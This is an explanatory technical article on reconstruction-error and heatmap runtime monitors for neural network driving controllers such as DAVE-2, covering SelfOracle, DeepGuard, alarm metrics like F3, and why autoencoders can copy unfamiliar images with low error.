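# Reconstruction-error and heatmap monitors for neural network controllers: how they work and when they fail

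## What these monitors watch and what they assume

A runtime monitor for a neural network controller is a separate program that runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely. The controller is the network whose outputs drive a machine, such as a network that turns camera images into steering angles. It produces an output for every image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and a steering angle alone doesn't show how reliable it is. Two kinds of monitor are meant to provide that warning. A reconstruction-error monitor uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it from the compressed form, and treats a poor copy as a sign that the image is unusual. A heatmap monitor computes a map of the pixels that most influence the controller's output and compares it with maps from ordinary driving. Both raise an alarm when a number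 passes a threshold, and both assume that something unusual signals a coming failure.

### DAVE-2, a network that steers

Much of the research on these monitors uses one controller, NVIDIA's DAVE-2. To build it, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*) mounted three cameras behind a car's windshield and recorded the video and the human driver's steering, collecting about 72 hours of driving by March 2016. They wrote the steering command as 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, because *r* becomes infinite on a straight road, while 1/*r* passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive).

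The network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. One layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers pick out visual features, and three fully connected layers turn those features into a steering command. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the mean squared error between the network's command and the human driver's. In this method, called behavioural cloning, the network learns to imitate a driver from examples, without being given rules about lane markings or road edges.

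Recordings of a competent driver are not enough to train the controller, because they rarely show the road from the wrong position. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated views, and paired each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. NVIDIA later renamed the system PilotNet. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the extra images mattered because a series of small errors can carry the car to a position outside its training data, from which it cannot recover. A controller's own mistakes can therefore lead to unfamiliar images even on a familiar road.

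On a typical local drive in New Jersey, the 2016 car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. The 2020 retrospective describes how narrow such competence can be. The team prepared for a demonstration in Las Vegas during a rainy spell, using training data from the course itself. The car drove worse when the sun came out. When the fencing and banners around the course changed, it failed to stay in its lane, and the engineers had to retrain the network on site. The network's output does not indicate that conditions have changed. In the 2016 paper, Bojarski and colleagues show the network an image of a forest with no road. The activations of its first two convolutional layers look mostly like noise, but the last layer still outputs a steering command.

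### Why failure belongs to the whole system

It is hard to judge a steering controller by whether it outputs the right angle. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that nobody generally knows the best angle for a new scene, and even if someone did, it would be hard to say in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. A network that reads handwritten digits is easier to check, since a person can look at the digit and give the right answer. Bojarski and colleagues note in their retrospective that the car's path depends not only on the steering angle but also on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road.

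Small errors can also add up. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three steering networks offline, by comparing their outputs with correct angles on a fixed series of images, and online, by letting them drive in a simulator where each output affects the next image. In one scenario the offline error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. Over 90 scenarios the two tests disagreed in 45.5% to 63.3% of cases, depending on the network. In all but two of the disagreements, the offline test passed a drive that the online test failed. In those two, the road was too short for the car to stray far enough to fail the online test.

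Stocco and Calzana define a network as misbehaving in a scenario if its outputs cause the system that contains it to violate that system's requirements. A crash caused by a burst tyre would not count, and neither would a single odd steering angle that the next few frames correct. In their experiments they look at collisions and at cars leaving the road, but the definition would also include uncomfortably jerky steering.

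Under this definition, experimenters choose the requirement, so the same drive can count as a failure in one study but not in another. The 2016 NVIDIA simulator triggered an intervention once the car was more than 1 m off centre, while Ul Haq and colleagues set the threshold for lane departure at 1.5 m and treated anything beyond about 1 m as unacceptable.

### From signal to fallback

Each monitor watches either the camera image or the heatmap. For each frame, it computes a score, a single number meant to be higher when the image or heatmap is more unusual. For images, the score is the reconstruction error. For heatmaps, it may be the average intensity, the change since the previous map, or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the map.

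A single unusual frame rarely makes a car leave the road, so the monitor next combines the scores from a window, a short run of consecutive frames. It can use their mean or their maximum. If four frames score 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the mean (0.375) doesn't trigger an alarm, but the maximum (0.9) does. Averaging filters out brief glitches, but it can also hide brief signs of real danger.

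The designer sets the threshold using only nominal conditions, meaning those the controller was trained for, because failures are too varied, and some too unexpected, to sample representatively. The designer chooses a target false positive rate ε, say 5%, and sets the threshold so that only that share of nominal windows should exceed it. During operation, a window that exceeds the threshold raises the alarm.

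An alarm is useful only if a person or system can act on it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, name two common responses: calling a human operator, or switching to a fallback with reduced performance. Switching to a fallback follows an older engineering pattern, the Simplex architecture. In this pattern, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a monitor hands control from a complex controller that engineers have not fully verified to a fully verified backup. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds its runtime protection on the Simplex pattern.

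A classical Simplex monitor checks the physical state of the machine against a safety boundary, for example how close an aircraft is to the ground. A reconstruction-error or heatmap monitor instead measures strangeness as a proxy for danger. Designers must also ensure that the fallback is safe, so that an emergency descent does not end in trees or on a road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a paper on model predictive control (which plans ahead by simulating the machine's motion), rejects the assumption that a catch-all safe manoeuvre always exists.

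### Seeing the input or looking inside the controller

A monitor that examines only the camera image treats the controller as a black box. SelfOracle, the reconstruction-error tool of Stocco and Calzana, works this way. It doesn't need access to the controller's parameters, so it can monitor a controller of any design. A white-box monitor also uses the controller's internal workings. ThirdEye, the heatmap tool of Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), is a white-box monitor because it computes the heatmap by differentiating the controller's output with respect to each input pixel.

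A black-box monitor's score depends only on the image, so replacing a good controller with a badly trained one doesn't change the score for any given image. The monitor can react only after the bad controller has steered the car into a position where the view is unusual, which may be too late. Stocco and colleagues add that the monitor and controller may generalise differently. The autoencoder may poorly reconstruct an image that the controller handles well, causing a false alarm, or accurately reconstruct one that the controller gets wrong.

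Hodge and colleagues observe that when a detector uses the model's own features, its performance becomes tightly coupled to the model's. Internal access may also add less than one would expect. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained failure predictors on the internal representations of a driving planner called VAD. The internal predictor reached an AUROC of 0.868, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing frame scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failing one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A predictor with only the vehicle's state, the driving command and the planned trajectory reached 0.924, and adding the internal features brought no statistically clear gain. The audit tested activations rather than heatmaps, and its predictors learned from labelled failures, which SelfOracle and ThirdEye don't need.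 Even so, a white-box monitor should have to outperform both a monitor that uses the controller's outputs and one that uses only its inputs.

### Counting alarms

To evaluate a monitor, researchers split recorded drives into windows and compare its alarms with what happened next. In a window that precedes a failure, an alarm is a true positive and no alarm is a false negative. In a normal window, an alarm is a false positive and no alarm is a true negative.

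The window before a failure has to end early enough to leave time for a response. Stocco and Calzana use a window of 30 frames, about three seconds, followed by a reaction period of 50 frames, more than four seconds, before the failure. An alarm that first sounds during the reaction period does not count as a successful prediction. They also discard 60 frames after each failure, while the car gets back on the road. Stocco and colleagues use a one-second window and move it from one to three seconds before the failure.

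Four measures follow from the counts:

- Recall is the share of failures predicted, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of normal windows with an alarm, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right, TP / (TP + FP).
- F3 combines precision and recall as 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall).

F3 equals 10 TP / (10 TP + 9 FN + FP), so a missed failure weighs nine times as much as a false alarm. Stocco and colleagues justify this weighting on the grounds that a false alarm annoys the driver, while a missed failure may cause a crash. The more common F1 score weights the two errors equally. The invented example below has 20 failures and 1,000 normal windows.

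| | Eager monitor | Cautious monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted (TP) | 18 | 12 |
| Failures missed (FN) | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms (FP) | 50 | 10 |
| Normal windows without alarm (TN) | 950 | 990 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Precision | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| F3 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The cautious monitor scores higher on F1 and the eager one scores higher on F3, so their ranking can depend on the measure chosen. Precision also depends on how rare failures are. If the eager monitor processes 10,000 normal windows and still only 20 failures, its recall and false positive rate stay the same, but its precision falls to 18 in 518, or about 3%. With one-second windows, a 5% false positive rate means a false alarm every twenty seconds of ordinary driving, on average.

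### The four premises

Stocco and Calzana state as their main working assumption that a model of normal driving will perform worse as the car approaches conditions the model has not seen. ThirdEye rests on the similar intuitions that heatmaps indicate how confident the controller is and that an anomaly detector can distinguish maps that precede failures from nominal ones. The full inference from an unusual signal to a useful warning needs four premises.

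1. The score rises when the input, or the controller's processing of it, is unusual. This is false if the autoencoder copies unfamiliar images well, or if the heatmap does not reflect what drives the controller's output.
2. What is unusual tends to lead to failure. This is false if the controller copes with most unfamiliar scenes, or if many of its failures happen in scenes that look and register as ordinary.
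3. The threshold keeps false alarms at the promised rate. This is false if nominal scores in operation differ from the scores that the designer used to set the threshold, or if the designer misjudged how often high scores occur.
4. The alarm comes early enough to act on. This is false if the score crosses the threshold only when the car is already leaving the road, or if the fallback needs more time than remains.

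The premises can fail separately. A monitor that drew its scores at random, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, would fully satisfy the third premise because it would raise false alarms in 5% of nominal windows, as intended, but it would predict only about 5% of failures. The expected false-alarm rate in nominal conditions is therefore no evidence for the first two premises. The fourth premise depends on the fallback as much as on the score. Stocco and colleagues treat three seconds, or about 40 m at 30 mph, as enough to avoid a failure in their simulator. Bojarski and colleagues allowed six seconds for a human to take over in 2016, though their figure also includes re-centring the car and restarting the system.

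## Reconstruction error as a measure of unfamiliar input

A reconstruction-error monitor works only if its autoencoder reconstructs ordinary driving images well and unusual ones badly. Training directly enforces only the first condition, because it uses only ordinary images. Poor reconstruction of unusual images has to come as a side effect of compression.

### How an autoencoder compresses an image

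An autoencoder consists of two networks joined end to end. The encoder *f* turns an image *x* of *D* pixel values into a code *z* = *f*(*x*), a much shorter list of *Z* numbers. The decoder *g* receives only the code and produces *x′* = *g*(*z*), an image of the original size. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss, which is the difference between *x* and *x′* over the training images. The images need no labels because each one serves as its own target. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the monitor computes the same difference for every new image.

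If the code were as long as the image, the network could copy any image pixel by pixel. A much shorter code prevents this. In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) tried codes of 15 to 400 numbers and settled on 25 for colour images of 66 × 200 pixels, which contain 39,600 values. Twenty-five numbers cannot describe every possible image of that size, but they can describe a road scene fairly well, because road scenes have so much in common. The code leaves out details that would reduce the training loss only slightly. Changing one code number at a time altered recognisable features of the decoder's output, such as the lane markings, the weather or the surrounding vehicles.

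This intuition can be stated exactly for the simplest networks. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, a paper by Pomerleau from the early 1990s, cites a proof that a linear autoencoder with *N* hidden units learns the first *N* principal components of its training images, which are the *N* independent directions in which the images vary most. The network keeps the part of an image that lies along those directions and discards the rest, so a familiar image loses little. If an image differs from the average in some other direction, the network discards that difference, which then appears as reconstruction error. Nonlinear networks follow this rule only approximately.

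### The error formula

Stocco and Calzana compare the image and its copy pixel by pixel and take the mean of the squared differences:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1 / *WHC*) Σ (*x*[*c*][*i*,*j*] − *x′*[*c*][*i*,*j*])²

*W* and *H* are the image's width and height in pixels, and *C* is the number of channels, usually three for colour images. The sum runs over every position (*i*, *j*) in every channel *c*. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling, and dividing by *WHC* makes the result an average.

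In an invented example, the images are grey and have 2 × 2 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so *WHC* = 4. In every training image, the two pixels of each column have the same value. A code of two numbers is then enough. The encoder averages each column, and the decoder fills each column with its average.

| Image | Top row | Bottom row | Code | Copy (both rows) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
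| Familiar | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 |
| Familiar with a speck | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.8 | 0.00125 |
| Horizontal edge | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.09 |

In the last row, each pixel of the copy is off by 0.3, so the error is 0.3² = 0.09, or 72 times the error for the speck. The training images never differed between top and bottom, and the code has no number for such a difference. But an all-white image would get a perfect copy even if the training set contained none, so a low error does not prove that an image is familiar.

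Averaging over all pixels also means that small objects have little effect on the error. If the copy is wrong by 0.5 at every pixel of a patch that covers 1% of the image, the patch adds 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the error. A difference of 0.05 across the whole image adds the same amount. A pedestrian missing from the copy may therefore add no more to the error than a slight difference in overall brightness.

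Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, show a related problem with two altered versions of one image. Adding random noise gives a mean squared difference of 91.7 from the original, and raising the brightness gives 90.6. By this measure the two changes are almost equal, yet convolutional networks tend to tolerate a change in brightness better than noise. Chen and colleagues prefer the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares 11 × 11 pixel patches:

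SSIM = (2*μ*ₓ*μ*ᵧ + *c*₁)(2*σ*ₓᵧ + *c*₂) / ((*μ*ₓ² + *μ*ᵧ² + *c*₁)(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² + *c*₂))

Here *μ* is the mean brightness of a patch, *σ*² is its variance, *σ*ₓᵧ is the covariance between the patch and its copy, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. A perfect copy scores 1, the noisy image 0.64 and the brightened one 0.98. The index responds strongly to damaged structure and weakly to a change in lighting, which is useful if the controller can handle lighting changes but a drawback if it can't.

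### Early uses in robots and cars

Pomerleau's monitor was part of the controller. His driving network for Navlab, a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, received a 30 × 32 pixel camera image and output a steering direction. He added a second set of outputs, trained to reproduce the image from the same hidden units. Training took about three minutes, during which a person drove a quarter to half a mile.

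Pomerleau scored each reconstruction as one minus its correlation with the input image. Correlation ignores differences in average brightness and contrast, which he had found could vary even on familiar roads. He then drove a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and ended as a two-lane street, and compared the score with the steering error (the difference between the network's steering and a person's). The two had a correlation of 0.92. That is high, but it comes from one stretch of road with one major change, and any quantity that jumped where the road widened would also have correlated well with the steering error.

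Navlab slowed down when the reconstruction error rose. Pomerleau also ran several networks in parallel, each trained on one type of road, and let the network with the lowest reconstruction error steer. Navlab drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph with this method.

The network used the same hidden units to steer and to reconstruct its input, so a poor reconstruction was direct evidence that the controller's features did not fit the scene. However, the hidden units also had to encode details irrelevant to steering. Pomerleau saw no harm from this in his tests, but suggested using separate hidden units if it became a problem. He left open whether reconstruction error would then still predict steering errors, as it must for a monitor with an entirely separate autoencoder to work.

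In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used a separate autoencoder on a robot that navigated by camera. When the autoencoder classified an image as novel, the robot switched from its neural network to a safe prior behaviour, which let it collect more training data in the new place. In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated 50% faster with the network than with the safe behaviour alone. Chen and colleagues describe the robot as a model race car in a hallway, and report that an image counted as novel if its mean squared error was above the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images.

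A street is much less uniform than a hallway. Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of autoencoder to images from real driving in Mountain View, California, and it produced blurry copies of familiar and novel images alike. They argue that a real road scene contains many details that should not affect steering, such as the shape of clouds or the colour of shop signs, and that an autoencoder working on raw images uses its limited code to represent them. Their autoencoder was small, with fully connected layers of 64, 16 and 64 units for images of 9,600 pixels, so a larger one might have blurred less. Their solution was to reconstruct heatmaps instead of camera images.

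### What a variational autoencoder adds

A variational autoencoder assigns each image a range of codes, rather than the single code a plain autoencoder assigns. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the decoder receives a random draw, *z* = *μ* + *σε*, where *ε* comes from a standard normal distribution. The decoder therefore has to produce a good copy from any code close to *μ*, which makes neighbouring codes decode to similar images.

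The loss also gains a term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from a standard normal one:

½ (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²)

The term is 0 when *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, and it rises to 2 if *μ* moves to 2 while *σ* stays at 1. Without it, training could shrink every *σ* to nearly 0 and make the network a plain autoencoder again. The term also limits how much information about each image the code can carry, so it acts as a bottleneck in addition to the code's length.

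A monitor can use the random draws to measure uncertainty. Amini and colleagues decode 20 draws for each image and compute a mean and standard deviation for every pixel. Their score divides each pixel's distance from the mean by its standard deviation and averages the result over the image. A given error therefore raises the score more where the 20 decoded images agree than where they vary.

The network was trained on daytime driving around Boston, and the threshold was set at the 95th percentile of the training scores. The monitor then flagged 97% of frames recorded at night and all frames from a malfunctioning camera. Night images differ from day images almost everywhere, so this is an easy test, and it does not show whether the car would have steered badly at night. Another drawback is that the weighting counts an error on another car less than an equal error on the road surface, because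 the copies varied most around adjacent vehicles, near the distant horizon and where snow lay beside the road.

Like Pomerleau, Amini and colleagues built the monitor into the controller by making one of the 25 numbers in the network's code the steering command. The network's steering loss on validation images was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary steering network of almost the same design.

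### SelfOracle

SelfOracle's monitor is separate from the controller. Stocco and Calzana drove ten laps by hand on each of three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator, in both directions and at no more than 30 mph, to collect 124,638 training images of nominal driving. They trained the controllers only on the images from the centre camera, a third of the total, and the autoencoders on images from the left, centre and right cameras, although SelfOracle checks only the centre image in operation. They altered 60% of the training images by flipping or shifting them, adding shadows or changing the brightness.

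These choices determine what the monitor treats as normal. An autoencoder trained on artificially shaded images should reconstruct real shadows well, which avoids false alarms. But training on side-camera images may make the monitor less sensitive when the car begins to drift, because those images resemble what the centre camera records when the car is off-centre.

Stocco and Calzana built five versions of the network that reconstructs the image:

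| Version | Structure | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One hidden layer | Current frame |
| Deep | Five fully connected layers | Current frame |
| Convolutional | Alternating convolutional and max-pooling layers | Current frame |
| Variational | An encoder that outputs a distribution of codes | Current frame |
| LSTM | Two LSTM layers and one convolutional layer | Preceding frames |

In a fully connected layer, every connection has its own weight, so the network learns what usually appears at each position. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image and can rebuild an edge or a texture wherever it occurs. This makes copies of familiar scenes sharper, but it can be a disadvantage in a monitor because unfamiliar scenes also consist of edges and textures. The variational version uses the same mean squared error as the others, without Amini and colleagues' weighting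 by uncertainty.

The LSTM version uses a long short-term memory network, which carries information from one step of a sequence to the next and learns what to keep and what to forget. It predicts the current frame from the *k* frames before it. With *k* = 3, for example, it uses frames 1 to 3 to predict frame 4. The error is the difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

A monitor that reconstructs one frame at a time has no information about order or motion, so its error would stay low indefinitely if the camera froze on an ordinary image. A monitor that predicts each frame from earlier ones can detect a sudden change, such as a vehicle entering the view, but it is less able to detect gradual changes. If fog already fills the earlier frames, the network may predict the next foggy frame accurately, which would keep the error low.

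Whichever version produces the errors, SelfOracle smooths them before comparing them with the threshold. Its filter is a simple autoregressive model, a formula that predicts the next value in a series from the last *k* values. Stocco and Calzana give each of those values the same weight, 1/*k*, so the filter is a plain average, which suppresses single-frame spikes:

filtered error at time *t* = (*e*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ₋₂ + … + *e*ₜ₋ₖ) / *k*

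The filter delays the alarm most when the error rises only slightly. If *k* is 5, the usual error is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.05, a lasting rise to 0.12 triggers the alarm after two frames, when the average reaches 0.06. A lasting rise to only 0.06 takes four frames to trigger it, or a little under half a second at the simulator's 10 to 12 frames per second.

The threshold comes from a statistical distribution fitted to the errors in nominal driving. In one illustrative run with DAVE-2, the error stayed low in sunshine and rose moderately in light rain, when the car no longer followed the centre of the road. It passed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road. The monitor works only if the error rises in this way as driving gets harder.

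### DeepGuard and graded alarms

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) relies on that pattern more heavily. It keeps SelfOracle's error formula and autoregressive filter, and links the size of the error to specific responses. SelfOracle only raises an alarm and leaves the response to another system, which Stocco and Calzana had not yet built. Hussain, Ali and Hong trained variational, deep and denoising autoencoders on 120,624 images of sunny driving in the same simulator. A denoising autoencoder receives a deliberately corrupted image and learns to output the clean one.

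DeepGuard has three levels of response:

- From 0.05 to 0.059, the system first waits to see whether the disturbance passes. Above 0.055, it warns the driver that the car may be leaving its lane.
- From 0.059 to 0.069, it also reduces the car's speed.
- From 0.069, it applies the emergency brake and hands control to the driver once the car has stopped.

Graded responses make a false alarm less disruptive, since a brief rise in the error does not stop the car. They also rely on the size of the error, not only on whether it exceeds a single threshold. Hussain and colleagues treat this size as the severity of the coming failure, because most of the collisions in their simulations happened above 0.069. But the formula measures only how much two images differ, so a bank of harmless low cloud could produce a larger error than an obstacle on the road because it covers more pixels.

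The bands are also fixed and narrow, with only 0.019 separating the lowest level from emergency braking. An autoencoder with a different design, or the same design retrained, may reconstruct every image slightly better or worse and so move ordinary driving into another band. Anyone who used DeepGuard with a different camera or autoencoder would have to determine the bands again.

### Reconstructing forecasts, states and actions

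Reconstruction works for any data that a model can learn to copy, and recent work applies it to a machine's motion and its controller's commands. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) monitors a simulated ferry and an indoor robot using a digital twin, a model that runs alongside a machine and imitates its behaviour. The twin is a transformer, a network that processes whole sequences. It takes a series of past states, such as the ferry's speed, rate of turn and roll, or the robot's position, and forecasts the next ones. A small additional network then reconstructs the forecast.

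Training reduces the sum of two errors. The forecasting loss compares the forecast with what happened, and the reconstruction loss compares the forecast with its copy. In operation, the outcome is not yet known, so the monitor uses only the reconstruction error to check whether the forecast resembles those from training. It can therefore raise an alarm before the forecast period begins.

The same design can miss forecasts that are wrong but look ordinary. Suppose the twin forecasts a speed of 12 knots, the reconstruction is 11.9 knots, and the true speed turns out to be 8 knots. The squared reconstruction error is only 0.01, so the monitor would not flag the forecast, even though the squared forecasting error is 16.

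To reduce the risk, Isaku and colleagues add an estimate of uncertainty. They run the forecast several times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and measure how much the results vary. They set separate thresholds for the error and the variance, each equal to the mean on validation data plus a multiple (for example, three) of the standard deviation. Each forecast then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether its error and uncertainty are high or low.

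The system reached an AUROC of up to 0.98 on the ferry and 0.96 on the robot, and outperformed a baseline that used forecasting error alone. The unusual cases came from wind, waves and currents for the ferry and from sensor noise for the robot, so these figures measure how well the system detects disturbances, not failures. For the robot, the uncertainty estimate added nothing to the classification because every forecast fell into one of the two confident categories, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of overconfidence.

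Measuring states also makes the alarm easier to interpret. The system calculates the error separately for each quantity and reports the three largest. In one example, the ferry's forward speed had the largest error, followed by its sideways speed and rate of turn. An operator can act on that more easily than on a single error for a whole image. But a monitor that receives only speeds and positions cannot detect fog or an unfamiliar object until it affects the machine's motion.

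A diffusion model can also reconstruct data. It learns to remove random noise from examples. Like the narrow code, the noise destroys part of the information, and the model has to restore it from what it learned in training. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to score actions. The method adds random noise to an action *a*, has the model remove the noise in a single step, and measures the distance between the result and *a*. The model also receives the current state *s*, because whether an action is normal can depend on the situation.

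Drivers in the training data might nearly always steer straight ahead on a straight road. If the monitor adds noise of 0.1 to a steering action of 0, the model might restore the action to 0.01, an error of 0.01. If the monitor adds the same noise to a sharp turn of 0.8, the model might change the resulting 0.9 to 0.2, an error of 0.6. On a sharp bend, the turn might be the familiar action and have the lower error.

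Wang and colleagues chose diffusion models partly because variational autoencoders tend to average distinct behaviours. If half the drivers at a fork turn left and half turn right, the averaged action is to drive straight ahead, which no driver did. A diffusion model can represent both turns and reconstruct each one accurately. However, its score depends partly on the noise drawn, and they report that checking several noise levels is more reliable than checking one.

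A second diffusion model scores states without regard to actions. Wang and colleagues use both scores during offline reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, rather than as an alarm during operation. Another model predicts the state an unfamiliar action would lead to. They count the action as beneficial if that state is familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state that would follow the best familiar action.

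*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses denoising errors to monitor robots in operation whose controller is itself a diffusion model that generates a short sequence of actions at a time. One monitor adds noise to that sequence and has the controller reconstruct it. Since the controller produced the sequence, it may reconstruct a bad plan as easily as a good one. A second version reconstructs the sequence using the previous state instead of the current one, so the error can also reveal a plan that doesn't fit the previous state. Another variant measures the error on the controller's original training task, which takes less compute because it avoids the many denoising steps. This variant came closest to matching STAC, a monitor that checks whether successive plans agree with each other. Some of the monitors in the comparison became much less accurate when the robot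 still succeeded despite small changes in its state.

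## Why an autoencoder can reproduce what it has never seen

Nothing in an autoencoder's training penalises it for copying unfamiliar images well. Physicists face the same problem when they use autoencoders to search particle collisions for signs of unknown particles. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, calls it outlier reconstruction. The input lies outside the training data but its reconstruction error is low, so a monitor would raise no alarm.

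### The linear case

Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that a linear autoencoder can always reproduce some inputs unlike its training data. Suppose the training data are centred on zero and the code has *d* numbers. Let *V* be the matrix whose columns are the first *d* principal components, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The fully trained network copies an input *x* as *xVV*ᵀ, which is the projection of *x* onto the subspace that the components span. This projection is the point of the subspace closest to *x*, so the error measures only how far *x* lies from the subspace.

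Now take any point *a* inside the subspace. It can be written as *a* = *cV*ᵀ for some list of *d* numbers *c*. Its copy is

*aVV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ = *a*,

because *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix. The copy is perfect and the error is zero. The proof puts no limit on the size of *c*, so *a* can lie as far from the training data as one likes.

Suppose the training points lie on the line *x*₂ = *x*₁ between (−5, −5) and (5, 5), and the code is a single number. The autoencoder reconstructs any point as (*m*, *m*), where *m* is the average of the point's two coordinates, and the mean squared error is ((*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2)².

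| Point | Distance to nearest training point | Copy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (3, 3.2) | 0.14 | (3.1, 3.1) | 0.01 |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1000, 1000) | 1,407 | (1000, 1000) | 0 |

The point (1000, 1000) is about a thousand times further from the training data than (1, −1), but only (1, −1) would trigger an alarm.

Camera pixels have a fixed range, so no image can be that far away. But the subspace also contains images within this range that never occurred in training, such as the all-white image that the autoencoder in the previous section's 2 × 2 example copied perfectly.

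### Non-linear networks

Practical autoencoders are non-linear, often because they use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network consists of linear pieces and switches from one to another when a unit turns on or off. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the training data there may be no more units to switch. If so, the network stays linear from there on, and the argument about linear autoencoders applies again.

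Bouman and Heskes tested this on small artificial datasets with two values per point. The data formed one cluster, two clusters or a curved band, with 100 points in each cluster or band. Most of the networks had a one-number code between hidden layers of five units, and one had larger hidden layers of 100 and 20 units. They mapped the reconstruction error over the plane and marked every area where it was below 0.1. With one cluster and ReLU units, such an area appeared well outside the data, and the error there was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. The curved band produced even larger areas of this kind, including in the larger network. With two clusters, the network also reproduced points in the empty space between them.

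Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at high and low inputs, did better. With one cluster, the low-error area ended roughly where the data ended, but with two, the error was still too low in a strip between them. Sigmoid units also make deep networks harder to train, so most designers prefer ReLU.

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten digits from MNIST that compressed each image into a code of two numbers. They decoded each point on a grid of codes into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error. After training on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found an image that resembled none of the three but had an error of 0.014. The lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times higher. After training on 0 and 1, they found an image that mixed the two digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on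 any training image was 1.61.

These images came from a deliberate search, so they show that such failures exist but not how often a camera would record one. The two-number code was also so small that it copied the training digits poorly, which made it easier for another image to get a lower error. The problem appeared in only some runs, depending on the digits chosen and the random starting values, and low-error areas sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Some of the well-copied images, such as a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, were desirable.

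This inconsistency is itself a problem for a monitor, because a designer who has only nominal images cannot tell from their errors whether a particular trained network has such an area. Bouman and Heskes therefore recommend searching for very unfamiliar images with low errors before relying on an autoencoder, using gradient descent if the code has too many dimensions for a grid search. Good copies of unfamiliar scenes could also explain why SelfOracle's convolutional version predicted almost no failures, but Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella, who developed the tool, do not establish the cause.

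### Plain images are easy to copy

Unfamiliar images can score low without any search. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it other kinds of images. They scored each image in bits per dimension, where a lower number means the model assigns the image a higher probability. This score includes both the reconstruction term and the Kullback–Leibler term.

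| Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, the familiar kind | 4.12 |
| House numbers | 3.63 |
| A single uniform colour | 2.49 |
| Random noise | 5.98 |

By reconstruction error, the blank images looked more familiar than the photographs, although the network had seen no blank images in training. The network also reproduced the house numbers well. Blank images are easier to reproduce because they lack the fine detail, such as fur and leaves, that the compressed code cannot hold.

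How easily a network reproduces an image depends partly on what the network has learned, not only on how plain the image is. When Xiao and colleagues trained the same kind of model on pictures of clothing, uniform images scored 4.21 and the clothing scored 3.20, so the unfamiliar images scored higher, as they should.

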